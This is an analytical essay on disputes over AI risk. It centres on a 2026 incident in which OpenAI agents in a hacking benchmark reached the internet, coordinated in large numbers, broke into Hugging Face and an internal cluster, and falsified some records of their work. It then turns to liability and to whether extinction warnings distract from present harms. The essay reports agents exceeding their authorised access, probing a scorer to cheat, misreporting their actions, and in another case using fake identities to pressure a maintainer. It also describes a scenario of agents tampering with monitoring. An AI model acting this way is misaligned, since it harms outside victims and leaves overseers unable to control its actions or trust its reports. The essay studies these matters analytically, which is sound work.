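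Critics count describing a program as deciding or escaping as hype about its capabilities, even when the tone is fearful, because a program could do these things only if it had aims and some grasp of its situation. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, made this complaint in a newspaper article that the university published in English. She wrote that OpenAI had reported the summer's largest incident as though its models were the main actors, as if the company had "given birth to a superpower".

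On 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive" (Riemer and Peter, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, 2026). The timing does not show that he was using the incident to make his product sound powerful, though a listener who had seen the news could easily connect the two. Bender and Hanna, who had already attacked the singularity claim, discussed it again in September alongside long posts about "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, 2026). Their objection therefore covers hopeful talk as well as fearful talk.

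### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a program has to exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they got online, exchanged messages through a shared service that supplied them with software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data, along with credentials for some of Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

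Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to look at its own agents. On 20 July it connected them to the intrusion, and it said so publicly the next day.

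OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. The group achieved things no single agent could have, partly because some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments.

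The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Their messages and reasoning show that they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. They were not trying to steal the answers, since they had already found a general way to produce them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, though all the falsifications METR saw were small.

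These findings have limits. The researchers had so much text to read that they left much of it to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The word "escaped" could mislead here. The agents reached the internet and other companies' computers without any person's approval, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the models' parameters never left OpenAI's machines. Sourbut, who takes the danger of rogue AI seriously, draws the same distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), writing that AI agents have already broken out of tests and into other systems, while full escape remains hypothetical. The distinction matters because OpenAI could still stop these agents by shutting down the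 computers they ran on, which would not work on a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

### Salvaggio on OpenAI's decisions

Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, is the critics' most detailed account of the incident. It attributes the incident to three decisions by OpenAI, which turned off the model's safety mechanisms, gave it impossible exercises with no way to quit, and left it an indirect route to the internet. He adds that nobody was watching. Salvaggio writes that people who forget these decisions end up blaming "a system from nowhere".

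OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had not applied the protections that surround ChatGPT. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce how often the research model attacked infrastructure in the same exercises by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the messages and the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was.

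Salvaggio overstates two points. OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards, not that it turned them all off. It knew only that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, not that they were impossible, and METR says ExploitGym's developers had included broken ones by accident. But Salvaggio is right that the trouble started with these exercises. The 198 made up 22% of all the exercises and 93% of those the agents discussed, so the agents were nearly fifty times as likely to discuss an unsolved exercise as any other.

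Salvaggio also objects to the figure of 1,200 agents, because about 95% of them were the same model, which OpenAI had run many times. If three independent inspectors each miss a fault one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one inspector with the same blind spot may all miss it one time in ten, so the extra copies add little protection. Salvaggio's objection is a good answer to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who described the agents as three successive secret "civilizations".

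It works less well as reassurance. The fact that the attackers were copies did not make Hugging Face any safer, and the copies did not all behave alike. Some read the messages and refused to join in, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Salvaggio accepts that what such systems do is worth worrying about, but thinks talk of minds makes it seem much scarier than it is.

### Cotra and Futrelle on the danger

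Cotra found the same incident far more alarming. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests it was supposed to pass. In this incident, more than a thousand agents had cooperated for days and researched ways to falsify their records. She thinks that after another jump of that size, AI agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, tamper with its monitoring and influence the training of later models, while the company handed the agents more and more of its work.

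Her percentage expresses a feeling about how far an AI system is from a takeover, not a probability. Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and they aimed their deception at a scoring program. But her scenario has some factual basis. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, which the company did not notice until 19 July.

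Futrelle compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are many. Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed one case. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of widely used code. These disclosures may also mean that companies had started looking, so they do not prove that such behaviour was becoming more common. But they do show that OpenAI's mistakes in a single test cannot explain all the incidents.

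Futrelle also writes that AI agents "can't actually feel excitement" and only act as though they do, so his alarm does not depend on attributing feelings to machines. He wants governments to regulate the companies aggressively, which suggests that fear of rogue AI does not always lead people to excuse its makers.

### Whether the two readings conflict

Part of the dispute is about what "rogue" means. Scientific American says the word suggests that an AI agent rebelled or became malicious, and quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, denying that the agent in question was "running amok". Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex whom Ahmed quotes, went further, saying that Anthropic's agents in one case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

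Scott Alexander answered this kind of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He agreed that OpenAI's model was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to, and assumed nobody had thought to tell it not to hack other companies. But he thought people who therefore deny that a misaligned AI went rogue "are missing the point". Safety researchers use "misalignment" to mean the gap between what people ask for and what they want.

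OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders cannot check Alexander's assumption. The transcripts are still evidence against applying Seth's description to this case. In one that Salvaggio quotes, the model wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then that its peers were doing it and "We should continue." Such text may not show that the agent understood what it was doing, but the agent had not simply mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

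Salvaggio and Cotra are mostly answering different questions. Salvaggio explains why OpenAI failed to prevent the attack, and Cotra asks what AI agents will do when a company fails to prevent such an attack. If a dog slips its lead and bites a neighbour, the dog chose whom to bite, but the neighbour can still hold the owner responsible. Likewise, a model can act in a way nobody intended and the company can still be held responsible, whether or not the model has a mind.

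Critics can reply that their concern is how people react, not logic. Some evidence supports them. Ziv Epstein and colleagues, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), found that describing an AI system as an agent instead of a tool changed how readers divided responsibility among the people involved. But that experiment was about art, and readers may judge a break-in differently. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same account of the Hugging Face incident, one with "the agents escaped" and the other with "OpenAI failed to contain its software", and asking how much OpenAI should pay.

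The readings do conflict over what will happen next. If human carelessness is the main cause, better monitoring and isolation should prevent most such incidents. Cotra expects more capable AI agents to get around these measures. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured supports Salvaggio's reading, since it would have turned 700 attackers into very roughly seven. But a single agent set up the main message board, and others joined within hours, so a few failures may be enough to cause another incident. Testing whether the reduction stays as large in stronger models would help decide between the two readings.

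### Liability for the acts of AI agents

Under negligence law, a company has to pay if it failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. If Hugging Face sued, it could point to the monitoring OpenAI did not run and the signs OpenAI missed in May. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited flaws nobody had known about. That answer would not help under strict liability, which courts apply to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, because the company has to pay even if it was careful.

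Safety researchers who warn that AI may get out of control have generally asked for its developers to face more liability. The Future of Life Institute called for this in the pause letter. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that governments should hold developers legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Bengio and Hinton also supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers who broke its safety rules. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

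The law professor Gabriel Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes strict liability, along with extra damages when a small accident could have been a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. To use invented numbers, suppose a break-in costs its victim $1 million, but one such break-in in a thousand would cause $100 billion of damage instead. Each break-in therefore carries an average of $100 million in harm that the developer would never pay for. Weil would let a court add a sum like that to the damages after a small accident, while the company can still afford it. This is one answer to the objection that liability cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

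Warnings about rogue AI may also make it harder for a company to escape liability, because they show that it foresaw the danger. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". If its agents attack another company in the same way, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it.

### Whether companies have blamed their models

Air Canada came close to blaming its own chatbot in a case decided in 2024. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information its agents gave, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about 650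 Canadian dollars. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

OpenAI did not go that far. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes Altman's first statement, "We had a significant security incident", which refers to the company and does not say that the model went rogue. Much of the dramatic language came from the press. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, quotes the Associated Press as writing that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, "did warn us". In August OpenAI wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed", the kind of phrase critics dislike. But in the same document it listed the safeguards it had not used, admitted that it had missed early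 signs and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". A company that wanted to put all the blame on its model would have left these out.

Companies can also avoid blame without invoking rogue AI. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses Altman of shifting blame onto users when he presented ChatGPT's restrictions as a burden imposed for the sake of people with mental health problems. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls it "accountability laundering" when the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each blame another. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru accuses the companies of lobbying for self-regulation so that nobody will hold them "liable through existing laws". She was speaking two days after their leaders signed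 voluntary safety standards at the White House.

That summer, the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed a case that shows how hard Crawford's question can be. During the institute's tests, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. If the attack had worked, the victims might have blamed the institute for running the test carelessly or the model's developer for how the model behaved, and saying that the agent "went rogue" would not have helped them decide between the two.

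The strongest support for the critics' suspicion is how OpenAI arranged the investigation. OpenAI let METR study the agents' conduct in detail but excluded its own investigation and planned remedies from the scope, and METR's researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The researchers also acknowledged that, while editing their own report, they had considered that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff did. According to AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, the incident also would not have triggered mandatory reporting under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. To apportion the blame, an investigator would need the power to demand records of who approved the tests, who knew about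 the warning signs in May, and why nobody turned the monitoring on.

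## Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Extinction warnings may keep people from dealing with wrongful arrests, exploited workers and the other harms that Gebru, Bender and their colleagues listed in 2023, even if the warnings neither sell AI nor excuse its makers. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, revived this complaint a week after Coxon resigned, by which time Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for a slowdown. She set aside what the executives believe and called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She also found the timing suspicious, because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and bans on AI in classrooms were gaining support.

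The complaint combines three claims that need different evidence. Warnings may make the public care less about present harms, use up the time and money of journalists, lawmakers and donors, or lead governments to adopt rules that suit the largest companies. A senator could neglect biased hiring software, for example, even if her voters worried about it as much as ever.

### The public's concern about present harms

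The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

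Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introductory text. Others saw five about its immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

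As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

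One result in the second experiment does suggest distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for this, the P-value was 0.051, just missing the threshold. The third experiment, which had a larger sample, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance.

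Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened.

The design may have made distraction hard to detect, because the researchers asked participants directly about immediate harms. Someone who has just read five stories about extinction may not think of biased software until a question mentions it, and may then rate it as a serious problem. The third experiment asked everyone about both kinds of harm, which would have reminded them even more. An open question, such as what worries people most about AI, would better test what they have in mind. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a voter who writes one letter to her senator has to choose a subject.

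Experiments in which people read five headlines in a few minutes also can't show the effects of years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A safety-minded commentary, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments do not justify that conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, more accurately describes them as evidence that the warnings don't distract individuals, which leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

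The experiments are also relevant to the advertising argument, because the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. But this doesn't show that they also thought it was better at routine work, such as answering an insurer's letters.

### Lawmakers, donors and summits

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that institutions, like people, have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects lose attention when extinction gains it. They could be present harms of AI, such as biased software, or subjects unrelated to AI.

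Suppose a parliamentary committee held two hearings on AI in 2022, both about present harms, and eight in 2024, five about present harms and three about extinction. A critic could complain that the share of hearings on present harms had fallen from 100% to 63%. A safety researcher could answer that the number of hearings on present harms had more than doubled. To settle the matter, they would need to know how many of these hearings the committee would have held if nobody had warned of extinction, and they couldn't get that directly from any record.

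Records can still rule out the strongest version of the claim, that money and laws to address present harms stopped coming after the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation, a major donor to AI ethics, gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also increased after the extinction statement. But ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI, so these figures might have risen further without the warnings.

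The British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. More than a hundred organisations and individuals had complained beforehand that the government was marginalising the workers and communities AI affects most. The organisers answered that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable as long as those bodies do that work.

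The British government made the choice more explicit in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This is a clear case of an official body putting severe risks ahead of a present harm. But the government also gave the institute a team to study crimes that people are already committing with AI, such as fraud and making child abuse images.

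The European Union's AI Act covers much more. It bans several uses of AI, such as predicting from a personality profile alone that somebody will commit a crime, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It sets requirements for systems used in hiring, credit, education and policing. It also requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a category that includes loss of control. The rules for general models took effect in August 2025. That November the European Commission proposed postponing most of the requirements for hiring, credit and similar systems, which were due in August 2026. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that it wanted to lighten the burden on business, though a critic might see distraction in this order of events.

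In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed discrimination, fraud and lost jobs as well as the testing of powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its protections against both present and catastrophic harms, because he considered them a burden on industry. State legislatures have since concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. California passed a law on catastrophic risk from the largest models in September 2025, and its governor signed one on companion chatbots two weeks later.

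Extinction warnings have not distracted voters from data centres either. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development in the November midterms. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, and in a Politico poll about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If executives were trying to divert the public from data centres that September, as Lennard suspected, they failed. However, many of the measures' supporters may have made up their minds earlier, and a nearby data centre is harder to forget than a biased formula used in a welfare office.

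### The distraction argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply to them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the argument precisely enough to evaluate. In their version, it runs as follows:

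1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their bills on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect: whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody from present harms. They agree that investment in generative AI rose greatly, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Their claim that there is "no evidence" that the worry caused the investment is too strong, since Altman has credited Yudkowsky with speeding up work on AGI, but ChatGPT is the more likely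 cause of most of the spending. They add that investors' money could also pay for work on present problems.

They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that executives in other industries are too. Tobacco and energy companies got the policies they wanted from governments by playing down the dangers of their products. The comparison helps explain why people are surprised when a company warns about its own products, although it doesn't show that AI companies gain nothing from doing so.

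Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer the discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically false pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would not fit a strategy of publicising danger. The OpenAI example is still compatible with the critics' suspicion, because a company could prefer to discuss distant risks in public while suppressing reports of faults in its current products.

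The researchers' main example on legislation is California in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other false content, but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his objections was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Present harms led to new laws in that case and catastrophic risk did not, although one state in one year can't settle the question for governments in general.

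Their objection to the second premise is more general. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that interest in one danger of AI may lead people to the others. They concede that the warnings could still cause some distraction. A laboratory with one safety budget, for instance, would have to choose how to spend it. Someone worried about bias might spend the money on removing prejudiced text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control.

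Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". They rely heavily on figures about searches, donations and policy from the end of 2023, only a few months after the extinction statement was published. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers have reason to check the evidence carefully. Most of it concerns public events that anyone can look up.

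### The White House commitments and regulatory capture

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and to have outside auditors evaluate them. A committee of each company's board would review reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball writes that the government announced no way to enforce it.

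Gebru objected two days later in her interview with Democracy Now!, saying that existential claims about AI were overblown and "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it.

This might happen in two ways. The first is through strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If every developer had to pay $2 million a year for audits, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20% and might close. The second is through weak rules, or promises that replace rules. Gebru was describing this second way when she complained about self-regulation.

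The White House agreement fits her description. It binds only the six companies, so it can't drive small competitors out of business. Start-up founders and investors in San Francisco welcomed the hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), which they probably wouldn't have done if it had threatened them. As Duball describes them, the commitments cover alignment, hacking and audits, but not artists' data or the pay of people who filter toxic text. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

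It is less clear that extinction warnings caused the capture. The warnings and that summer's hacking incidents helped bring about the meeting. But Trump already opposed federal legislation on AI and Congress was deadlocked, so without the warnings the companies might have faced no new demands. The agreement also did not exempt the companies from existing law. Anthropic warned investors that week of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

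Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that by December the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and had set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company keeps its word, but they don't give anyone the power to punish a company that breaks it.

Many people who take catastrophic risk seriously asked for much stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute had wanted regulators, liability and, if necessary, a government moratorium. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which left small developers alone by applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic, whose leaders warned about extinction most openly, asked for changes that weakened the bill and then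 said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. These companies and investors would not need to spend so much opposing regulation if extinction warnings reliably produced rules that suited them.

Sam Altman's record gives the critics more support. In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Such licences could have protected OpenAI from newcomers. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model.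 He had turned against regulation once it became likely, so the warnings may have earned OpenAI a reputation for responsibility without constraining it much.

Some executives later changed their minds again. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation but by June were complaining that his improvised restrictions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Companies may want predictable rules for ordinary business reasons, whether or not anyone fears extinction. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argues that AI companies need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest. Gebru could agree with that, and it is compatible with the pause letter.

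### The dispute over Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders has spent decades opposing corporate power, so critics of the AI industry were dismayed when he began to repeat its warnings. In a speech in February 2026, he said that knowledgeable people thought superintelligent AI could threaten the human race, and then he met Yudkowsky. Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, responded with an essay, *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, complaining that even politicians who distrust Silicon Valley had accepted its central story that AI is about to transform everything. Sanders's staff had warned in a report that AI could replace 97 million jobs, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT.

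Scherer's distraction argument is unusual because the neglected danger is financial. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, made up almost 40% of the S&P 500's value. Big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, increasingly with borrowed money. Many of the loans for data centres come due within a few years, so Scherer thinks a crash is likely even if AI does transform the economy, but more slowly than investors expect.

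He supports this with a much weaker argument about the technology. He writes that language models only predict what a user expects to hear, and he cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%. The study tested tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. But his warning about debt could be right even if the models are useful. Railways transformed nineteenth-century Britain, but many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s lost their money.

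In September Sanders went further. In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Walker (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". His plan with Representative Greg Casar included banning superintelligence, pausing advanced research and seeking international treaties. Jacobin's Leigh Phillips defended Sanders and wanted unions and government regulators to confront AI's dangers together, without treating the whistleblowers as tools of the industry.

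Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 1 December. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him complaining that Congress was allowing companies to deploy a possibly lethal product "without even the most basic safeguards". He also spoke of jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and cited the votes against data centres as a message to Congress. He thus added extinction to the older concerns as a further reason to restrain the same companies.

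Scherer could reply that the bill shows what Sanders would do first. A ban on superintelligence would not protect a worker from an unfair scheduling program or a pensioner from a stock market crash. The pause might cool the investment boom, but it might also cause the crash Scherer fears. Sanders can support separate bills on those problems. Whether he gives them as much time will be better evidence of distraction than how long he talks about extinction.

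### Common causes

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, AI researchers who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, answered the distraction charge in August 2023. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they argue that present harms and extinction risk share some causes, so measures against one can help with the other.

One such cause is that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend. A program in the American health system was supposed to direct extra care to the patients who needed it most, but it used each patient's past medical costs as a measure of need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were, which its designers had not intended. Brauner and Chan think a far more capable system could pursue a badly chosen goal in the same way, with much worse results.

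The other cause is competition without enough accountability. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot too early, and it produced threats and insults. The Dutch tax authority used automated risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which drove them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressure to lead companies to give powerful AI more control with too little testing.

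They asked for democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, meaningful human control of critical decisions, and more public money for research on safety and social effects. Bender and Gebru had asked for much of this, including public research and a say for the people AI affects. An auditor with access to a company's models could check them for both racial bias and attempts to evade monitoring.

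Their argument is stronger for measures like these than for the technical work. Replacing medical costs with a better measure of illness would have made the health program fairer, but it would not show anyone how to align a superintelligence. In the Dutch case, part of the problem was that officials treated poor families as suspects, and a perfectly reliable program could have carried out that policy even more efficiently. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

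The journalist Kelsey Piper replied differently in September 2026, arguing that AI able to improve itself would make the present problems worse. On this view, nobody can protect workers or limit the power of a few companies for long while ignoring what those companies are trying to build. For example, a union might win a contract that limits how a film studio may use AI to write scripts. If a much stronger system let the studio do without writers two years later, the union would lose most of its power to enforce the contract.

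Piper's argument gives people who care mainly about present harms a reason to care about self-improving AI, even if they doubt that it will kill anyone. It will not persuade those who think such AI is a fantasy. It also gives no reason to postpone helping people whom AI is harming now. A man wrongly arrested because of a false facial match needs a lawyer and a rule against such arrests this year, whatever AI can do in 2030.
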